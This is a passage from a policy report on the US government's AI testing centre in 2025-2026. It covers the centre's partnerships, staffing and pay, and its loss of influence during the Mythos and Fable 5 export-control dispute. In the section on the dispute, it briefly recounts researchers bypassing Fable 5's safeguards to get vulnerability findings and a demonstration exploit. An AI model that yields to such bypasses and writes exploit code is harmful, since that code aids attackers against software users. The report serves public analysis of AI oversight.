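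The centre's own account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), adds almost nothing to the companies' posts. In three short paragraphs, it confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements and refers readers to those posts for the details. The companies therefore chose most of what the public knows about these tests. Both describe problems they could fix, and neither mentions delaying or cancelling a release because of the testers' findings.

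### Partnerships with OpenMined, Scale AI and the General Services Administration

The centre shares work with other organisations because its staff is small. It has signed collaborative research and development agreements with OpenMined and Scale AI. Such agreements let a federal body and an outside partner do research together, and the body can keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years.

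OpenMined, a non-profit that writes free software for computing across organisational boundaries, signed its agreement with the centre in spring 2026. NIST announced that the two would research privacy-preserving evaluations. A developer does not want to give away its model's weights, and a government tester does not want the developer to see the test questions, which may be classified or may end up in the next model's training data. Secure computation software can let a test run without either side showing its material to the other, and release only an agreed result, such as a score. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes the goal as testing AI without compromising confidential data. If the method works on frontier models, developers would risk less by giving testers deep access. It would be less useful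 for the work with OpenAI and Anthropic, where testers improvised and needed to see much more than a score.

Scale AI, a company that builds tests and other data for AI developers and governments, signed its agreement in February 2025. The first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, came out 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem has 600 questions that a legitimate chemist might ask but that could also help someone make something dangerous. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

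Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, the models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and the models usually answered even questions they had identified as open to misuse. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

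Scale also hoped to learn how much a model could help a novice, but measuring that directly requires an uplift study. DualChem is better suited to comparing models and showing where safeguards are poorly targeted.

Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train on them. This is difficult because anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's servers has to send the questions there. Methods like those OpenMined is working on could remove that weakness.

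The partnership gives the centre expertise and labour that it would otherwise have to pay for. Scale has a commercial interest in the government wanting more tests, and Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field. Scale's independence is also open to question because Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025.

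The third partnership, with GSA, concerns the AI that the government buys. GSA runs USAi, a secure platform where federal agencies can try out chat, coding and summarising tools. MeriTalk reported that, under the March 2026 memorandum NIST announced, the centre will choose and interpret tests and try models out in real federal work. On balance this adds to the centre's workload, but GSA supplies the platform, and the centre gains some influence over developers that want federal customers, since they have a reason to care how their models perform. That influence is mostly over finished products, though, and how useful a model is in an office is a separate question from how dangerous it would be if an attacker used it.

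### Voluntary access and independence

Companies can withdraw all of this access, so a tester may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result or to insist on another two weeks when a launch date is close, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not have to accept what AI systems produce on institutional faith, without evidence they can verify. Voluntary testing with unpublished results requires a lot of that faith. Members of Congress have also had trouble seeing the evidence. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the senator wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that they had stopped the centre's publications.

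Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that compulsion would end candid sharing. In October 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and one of the recipients of Budd's letter, warned against overregulation and called for deeper collaboration with industry (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). The 2025 collaborations lend some support to the argument about candour. A law could require a developer to hand over a model on a certain date, but it could hardly require daily conversations with engineers or their honest opinions about which part of a safeguard is weakest. If the tester could also fine the company, the company's lawyers would probably want to check every answer first.

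A law could require some cooperation and leave the rest voluntary, as American aviation has done for decades. Manufacturers must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it, while pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA and receive some protection from penalties. A similar law for AI could guarantee early access to every frontier model and leave the closer technical work voluntary. The fear that companies would stop talking is a good reason not to punish them over what their engineers volunteer, but a much weaker reason to oppose a basic right of access.

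Developers' goodwill is also most reliable when testing serves their own interests. A company wants to know about a security hole that it can close in a day, because a criminal might otherwise find it. A finding that the model itself is too good at hacking is less welcome, because the company may have to restrict or postpone the product. The detailed findings in the two companies' accounts of September 2025 all concern flaws in products and safeguards. OpenAI adds that the centre had evaluated its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but gives no results from that work. The published findings show that companies cooperate when their interests match the public's, but provide little evidence of what happens when those interests differ.

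The agreements' coverage is also incomplete. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Meta and Nvidia were among the six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Neither company appears in the centre's 2024 or 2026 announcements.

White House pressure may be a greater weakness than reliance on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026 reports emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let the UK institute test new models (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, and had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The companies apparently complied, although the request had no legal force and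 they had worked closely with the British testers for over a year. The US centre is exposed to the same kind of pressure. Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office by November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and engineers may be less frank with testers if they do not know who else will hear what they say.

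## The 2026 Mythos dispute and the US centre's loss of influence

Between April and July 2026 the US government began deciding who could use new American AI models, and when. The US centre had access to the models and staff who understood them, but cabinet secretaries and White House officials made the decisions. Most of what outsiders know about the centre's influence comes from company statements and anonymous officials, and these accounts partly conflict.

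### Who had Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities so quickly. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations, which used it mainly to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

Access within the government was haphazard. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, was using the model even though its parent, the Department of Defense, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The US centre was reportedly testing the model too. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and civilian departments defend themselves, had received only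 a briefing from Anthropic. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump wanted to cut its budget by as much as $707 million. The Treasury and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were both negotiating access for civilian agencies.

CISA got the full model in the first half of June, around seven weeks after Axios reported the gap. Cairncross's office had still not told the agency how to use it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

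The centre was better placed than most agencies because it had the model early and had been working with Anthropic for almost two years. But it struggled in the following months because it lacked authority.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It covers AI and cybersecurity, and its third section creates a voluntary process for testing new models. As set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works like this:

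1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and a threshold for the most capable ones.
2. The NSA's director determines that a model has passed the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that wants to take part can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
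5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described it as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and a public launch. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

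The order gives NIST a minor part. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the tests and the access scheme. Before making a determination, the NSA's director must consult Cairncross, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios and CISA, but not NIST. The order does not mention the centre. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that reporting, in which the winners were Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

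There was a case for giving the NSA the lead, because it knows more than NIST about how states break into networks, and much of that knowledge is secret. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O’Brien, collects the mostly favourable views of their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The colleagues' main worry was that the threshold measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. They also wanted the process to include models that companies use internally and never release, and they doubted that government testers could keep up with the number of new models without outside help.

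The order provided no new funding, so agencies must carry it out from their existing budgets. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but had not requested 2027 funding for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the lack of funding and adds that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if a major developer declines to join.

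Trump also included a clause under which nothing in the section on testing authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

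A report by researchers at Amazon alarmed the government. They had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. To judge how serious this is, a tester has to find out what the bypass lets an attacker do that weaker tools do not.

Anthropic later made that comparison. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the export controls denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company.

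Anthropic also explains why a bypass may do little harm. It set the classifiers that filter requests to Fable 5 to block many that are probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore gain only the model's help with routine defensive work that was blocked as a precaution. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in that category. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the test is simple enough that the centre could probably have repeated it within days.

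The centre had tested the model shortly before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that this work had little effect. It attributes the ban to a struggle for influence over the president among Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. It also cites a *Politico* report naming seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of whom came from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration on the following Monday.

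The legal route made it easy to leave the testers out. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the letter's legal grounds as a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule meant to keep American goods from foreign military intelligence services. Neither had been used this way before. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions since 2009, it had also told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter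 overturned.

The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted. Outsiders could not see what technical evidence, if any, Lutnick had relied on.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

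By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The centre's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the government's own testers thought highly of the original safeguards, the technical case for taking Fable 5 away from the public was weak. But the centre has not published its own account, so its opinion is known only through Anthropic.

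According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He did not cite test results to justify the reversal. Transformer again described political pressure, reporting that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Technical evidence carried so little weight partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what kind of finding should lead to a ban. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scores would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's comparison holds. Officials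 could check frightening reports against such a scale. But the companies drafting it would be setting the standard for their own models, and writing AI security guidelines is one of the centre's official duties.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for their research. It made these promises to "designated government partners" and did not name the centre. By then the company had been dealing with Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national security agencies. Lutnick had planned for the centre to be industry's main contact for testing, but that plan had failed by the end of the summer.

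### The delay of GPT-5.6

On the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced a preview of its next model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 organisations. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request, and Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices. Sam Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

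The process was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had strong reason to agree to it because the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models. OpenAI made clear that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

The centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. After that, the Commerce Department approved a wide release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, which drew on reporting by Axios. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026).

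The handling of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the centre's work mattered, though Transformer describes the centre as peripheral to this decision too. Both accounts could be true. Two White House offices chose to hold the model back, and the centre then tested it before it was approved. Nobody outside the government knows whether a bad result would have prolonged the delay.

With Fable 5 as well, the clearest sign of the US centre's influence came when officials needed grounds for lifting a restriction. The decision to impose the restriction was faster and more political. A tester can be useful at that later stage, but this is a much smaller role than advising on whether a model is dangerous in the first place.

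### The testing process since August

The agencies had until 1 August to design the process Trump had ordered. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Despite the agreement, Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

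Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that members of Congress had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" by early August. The public still does not know where the threshold lies, whether the NSA has designated any model, or which agency does the testing during the 30 days. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the centre as playing a role in the framework, and Transformer had heard during the summer that this role would be "crucial". A crucial role would restore influence to the centre, because under the order NIST is only consulted.

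Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A published threshold could show developers how to keep a model just below it, and the tests may reveal how the NSA breaks into networks. The case for keeping the rules for choosing trusted partners secret seems weaker. A company on the list can use a powerful model to repair its systems weeks before its competitors can, and a company left off cannot find out why. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed in October that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

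In September Trump also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the voluntary safety accord. By November his administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.

### What the centre stopped publishing

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the executive order took effect. Internal testing was to continue. Officials were increasingly worried at the time about AI helping people carry out cyber attacks or make biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might give an attacker ideas.

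Three days later the government cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5. An independent report on Fable 5's safeguards would have been especially useful then, but the centre could not publish one.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that public results help other researchers improve their own tests and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese models. His letter asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible.

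In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to explain the halt by 1 September. He also complained that the centre had reportedly stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship in its evaluations of Chinese models, although its tasks under the AI Action Plan included researching the subject and, where appropriate, publishing the results. He asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

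The halt was not complete. Khanna's letter also cites a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which the centre and the UK institute carried out together and NIST posted in July. Scale AI published its chemistry test in October, and the centre released its draft guide to uplift studies in November. The Associated Press (AP) therefore overstated the halt when it reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Most likely, the centre's reviews of American models stopped in June and have not resumed, while its reports on Chinese models resumed without the material on propaganda. Its work on methods seems to have continued throughout.

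The pause was supposed to last while the administration implemented the order. By that reasoning, it should have ended once the framework was complete in August, unless officials decided to make it permanent.

A testing body that cannot block a release has few ways to make its findings hard to ignore. One is to publish them. Another is to be credited in developers' system cards, as the UK institute still is. Transformer noted that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The centre may have found fewer, or the companies may have kept its results out of the cards.

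### Reporting to the White House

In October the White House planned to move three senior officials from the centre into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a White House official who spoke to The Information, whose report Reuters cited. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration made decisions on AI. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre about six months earlier, around the time Mythos Preview appeared.

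In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director at the time. It formally remains part of NIST, but because no statute establishes it, the administration can change whom its staff answer to without asking Congress.

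In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. Clayton leads a new body called the Super Intelligence Force. When AP asked about the centre, the White House replied with a statement about the force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. It did not explain how the force and the centre would divide model testing.

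Supporters of the new arrangement argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, though it has not yet brought any new money. The events of June support the claim about prominence. Seven officials, none of them from the centre, discussed what to do about Mythos, and a tester who reports directly to Cairncross has a better chance of being heard next time.

Critics fear that political staff will alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. AP contrasts the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. The critics have no published example of a changed finding, but one would be difficult to detect because so few reports are published. The choice of office also matters because Cairncross, who would take the centre's results to the president, is one of the officials who stopped the public from seeing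 them. He and Kratsios also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, so the centre's staff could end up testing whether their own superiors were right to ask.

FAS makes a similar objection to the NSA's role under the executive order. It reads the order as having the agency's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. The text is ambiguous. Three agencies develop the tests together, and the sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both. Even on the narrowest reading, the NSA helps develop the tests and makes the final decision on at least one of the two. The NSA also hacks foreign networks as part of its work. A model that is very good at hacking is a danger to American companies but a valuable tool for the NSA, so the agency may see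 advantages in keeping what it learns to itself.

FAS proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the NSA decides. These centres have secure buildings and experience with classified work, and they do not take money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. FAS accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, and time is the bigger problem when developers offer 30 days at most. The proposal would work best if the centres helped to build and check the tests in advance, so that they did not start from nothing for each new model.

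## Hiring and losing staff at the US centre

The centre probably has only a few dozen staff, so it could hardly spare the three officials whom the White House planned to move in October 2026. Outsiders have to estimate the headcount from other figures because NIST's web pages about the centre don't give one.

### Headcount and teams

IFP's prices imply about 33 people at the US centre for fiscal 2026, which fits within the 67 or so full-time AI staff across NIST a year earlier. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If that comparison refers to the UK institute's technical staff, who numbered more than 100, the US centre had roughly 30. These estimates for 2026 are fairly close, but they do not show how many people the centre had in 2024 or lost in 2025.

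NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams. The Cyber and Chem/Bio teams build and run tests of dangerous capabilities. Agent Security attacks AI agents and writes guidance on protecting them. Frontier Assessment measures the general abilities of American and foreign systems, tests models with their developers before release and briefs officials. Applied Systems examines how AI performs in real work, partly through uplift studies. Partnerships manages the agreements with developers. With 33 people, the centre would average five or six per team. NIST counts 17 tasks for the centre under the AI Action Plan, about one for every two employees.

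None of the centre's six teams was hiring, so higher salaries would not have helped them recruit. In December 2025 the centre was still looking for software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and security experts, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited them to register for federal jobs, guest research and joint work with non-profits. NIST does not explain the change, but a lack of money is a likely reason, since the loan that supplied a third of the centre's budget was due to end on the day NIST updated the careers page.

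The centre's best-known researcher is Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Transformer reports that he joined in 2024 and was still there in July 2026, and that many people rate the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

### Routes into the centre and what they pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees, has a maximum of $195,200, which IFP used in its cost model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, compares that maximum with AI industry pay in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief dated 31 March 2026. The brief cites Levels.fyi, a website that collects salaries, for the median pay of a software engineer in the industry, which is more than $500,000. Famous researchers can ask for far more, and Meta reportedly offered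 some of them packages worth up to $1.5 billion in 2025.

Bonuses narrow the gap a little. An agency can pay a yearly bonus of up to 25% of salary and an award of up to $10,000 on its own authority. For someone at the top of the scale, that would come to

$195,200 × 1.25 + $10,000 = $254,000

but total pay cannot exceed $250,600. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, can approve bonuses of up to 50%, but because of the ceiling this does nothing for the engineers who are hardest to recruit.

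| Post | Annual pay | Share of a $500,000 industry median |
|---|---|---|
| New posts NIST requested for the centre in 2027, average | $145,500 | 29% |
| Top General Schedule salary, 2025 | $195,200 | 39% |
| Top General Schedule salary with bonuses, 2025 | $250,600 | 50% |
| Software engineer at IFP, May 2026 | $165,000 to $245,000 | 33% to 49% |

The last row comes from a job advertisement in the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026). A think tank with 35 staff was offering an engineer more than the average NIST expects to pay for its new posts, although that average may include some junior and support jobs. So the centre has to compete with Washington non-profits as well as with OpenAI.

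IFP expects the centre to need ways around the General Schedule limit for senior researchers and team leaders, such as NIST's special senior posts for scientists and technical experts, or the "excepted service", which covers jobs outside the normal competitive hiring rules. OPM can also grant "critical position pay" of more than $250,600. The America First Policy Institute suggests that OPM extend this to certain AI jobs, which implies that it was not generally available for them in March 2026.

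The House bill to write the centre into law would allow up to 15 experts on special pay. That is almost half the staff of a 33-person centre, but only 8% of the 185 people that IFP's full budget would pay for. The America First Policy Institute proposes a similar scheme for the whole government, which could hire up to 20 AI experts on the flexible terms that the Pentagon already uses for some specialists.

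OPM has also given agencies "direct-hire authority" for technical AI jobs until 2028, which lets them skip most of the usual ranking and selection rules. This makes hiring faster but does not attract more applicants.

Fixed-term posts may suit people who would accept lower pay for a year or two but not for a career. FedScoop reported that Kratsios recommended such "tours of duty" to Congress in July. The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, in cohorts of 1,000. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, but how many of them could test a frontier model is unknown. Agencies have to pay the fellows' salaries, so the scheme helps the centre only if the centre has money for them. Testers on short terms may also leave soon after they have learned the centre's tools and won the trust of the developers'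 engineers.

The centre can also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, non-profit or federally funded research centre can lend an employee to an agency and share the cost. Another agency can also lend an employee and keep paying their salary. The Institute for Progress considers both arrangements stopgaps that would not be enough to staff even its cheaper, "limited" version of the centre. A borrowed professor need not take a pay cut, but the act does not cover loans from private companies, which build most frontier models. The Pentagon can borrow staff from companies through its own exchange programme with industry, and the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend that programme to AI jobs across the government.

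Guest researchers work at the centre under separate arrangements from employees, and the Applied Systems team takes part in a National Academies research associateship programme, which takes applications in February and August. Employees of the centre must be US citizens, which excludes many researchers at American AI companies regardless of the salary offered.

### The losses of 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, shortly after President Trump took office. She later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies that signed testing agreements with the institute while she led it.

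The new administration was then dismissing federal employees on probation, who are in the first year or two of a job and have little legal protection. The institute had begun hiring only about a year earlier, so most of the people it had recruited directly were at risk of dismissal. The number it lost is not public, but key staff had left NIST by June.

The rest of NIST was also short of permanent leaders. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a set of slides from the agency's acting director, listed acting heads for its finance, legal, safety, facilities and standards coordination offices and for one of its laboratories. Those offices handle much of what a new team needs, such as contracts and floor space. NIST had no permanent director from January 2025 until 30 June 2026, when Arvind Raman took office.

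### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. Within days the administration replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

Accounts of what happened differ. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In that version, Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary, the *Washington Post* reported that officials asked Burns to resign after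 the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

The change of director is certain, but the reason for it comes from press reports, and the administration has not given one publicly. The timing makes the reported reason plausible. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports that earlier in the year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that companies doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic. Anthropic was also challenging its designation as a supply chain risk in court.

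Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A named Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Axios, and another said that Raman would serve as acting director. The department gave no reason. An unnamed official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. Raman had been at NIST for less than three weeks, so if the official is right, he began the search almost as soon as he arrived. But the department's April statement announced Fall as the centre's "next Director", with no indication that the appointment was temporary.

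Fall left less than three weeks after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models. No published evidence connects the two events. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* describes the resignation as one of several departures, including that of David Sacks, who left in March with no replacement named.

The department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Almost four months later, on 8 November, AP reported in the story carried by ABC News that the centre still had no permanent leader. The centre's home page does not list a director either.

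Raman is a mechanical engineer who was dean of engineering at Purdue University. He has worked with NIST researchers on nanotechnology, but this is his first federal job, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). He has to run the centre as well as NIST, whose laboratories the administration wants to cut. An acting director can keep tests going, but will find it harder to promise a recruit what the job will be in a year or to persuade a developer that an informal understanding will last.

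### Conflicts of interest

Most people who know how to train and test frontier models learned it at a few companies, and the centre has testing agreements with five of them. Its most useful recruits are therefore likely to have worked for a company it tests, and may own shares in it.

One argument for keeping such people out is that a tester who owns shares in a developer may gain if its model gets a good report or a rival's gets a bad one. Even after selling the shares, the tester may still have friends at the developer or hope to return to a much higher salary. Trade secrets are also at risk, because a former Anthropic researcher at the centre may see an unreleased OpenAI model and then return to Anthropic. Developers give access voluntarily, so a company that distrusts one tester can share less with the whole centre, even if that tester has done nothing wrong.

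Under a strict ban, the centre would have to recruit from universities, non-profit evaluators and other agencies. Some candidates there are excellent, but few have worked inside a frontier company, where they would have learned which results a developer tends to leave out. They may also have conflicts of interest, since AI companies fund academic research and supply researchers with computing power. The ban would also apply to Christiano, who came from OpenAI. He had been a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, but gave up that position to join the government.

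Burns had worked for two of the companies that the centre tests, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the press accounts are right, only his time at Anthropic seems to have counted against him. A rule against conflicts of interest would have applied equally to his time at OpenAI. His removal looks more like a result of the government's quarrel with Anthropic than of a considered policy on testers' independence.

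Appointing him still posed a problem. Federal ethics rules generally expect new officials to stay out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, although the agency can allow them to take part. The director's most urgent matter was Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. He would have had to stand aside from both and miss much of the job, or take part and risk being accused of favouring a former employer.

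Recusal works better for ordinary testers. A former Anthropic engineer can test models from Google, OpenAI and Chinese companies while colleagues test Claude. But in a team of five or six, one recusal removes a large share of the expertise, and the person recused may be the one who knows that developer's systems best. A larger centre could manage this more easily, which is a reason for a bigger budget even if the number of tests stays the same.

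Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so a recruit with shares in an AI company would usually have to sell them or avoid much of the centre's work. The America First Policy Institute lists this among the reasons experts hesitate to join the government. If the company's value is rising quickly, selling can cost a recruit far more than the lost salary. The government can let officials who must sell postpone the tax on their gains, but it does not compensate them for growth they miss. Divestment still seems a reasonable demand of people who test models and have a say in the findings, because a large shareholding would look like a conflict of interest however carefully they worked.

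If a cooling-off period makes researchers wait a year after leaving a company before they can test its models, much of what they know about those models will be out of date. If testers must wait a year after leaving the centre before they can work for any AI company, fewer will join the centre. A narrower rule could let testers take a job at a company but forbid them to deal with the centre on its behalf, or to work on products that compete with unreleased models they have tested. The restriction on competing products would be hard to enforce.

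The centre would have conflicts of interest among its own staff if it took part in the America First Policy Institute's proposed "Tech Force Reserve", because reservists could work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector jobs. They could help test Chinese open-weight models, which would not expose an American rival's secrets, or help with AI tools for federal offices. Giving them access to an unreleased model from their employer's competitor would be much harder to defend.

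If the centre published its methods and results, outside experts could check the methods and question a suspiciously favourable result. This would offer some protection against biased testing without making recruitment much harder. While the pause on reviews of American models lasts, the public has to rely on the testers' integrity and the government's internal checks.

### Why people stay or leave

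Officials and think tanks mostly blame pay for the government's difficulty in hiring AI experts. Kratsios told the House committee that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and FAS adds that federal rules make it hard to recruit them quickly and to keep them. The pay gap is real, but these are the views of people trying to hire, and no published survey or exit interviews show what the centre's own researchers thought when they left.

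Christiano's career suggests that pay is not the only reason staff stay or leave. He remained at the centre through a change of president, two years of small budgets and the removal of "safety" from its name. But he is unusually committed, and pay may matter more to colleagues with student loans or young children.

The centre tries to recruit people who care about the work itself. NIST describes it as "a startup within government", and both its recruitment pages mention that leading companies bring it their most capable models for testing before release. The America First Policy Institute agrees that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission and culture. But researchers who come for influence may be disappointed when cabinet members restrict a model with little regard for the tests. Researchers have also had less chance to publish since June, which matters to those who want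 to do so.

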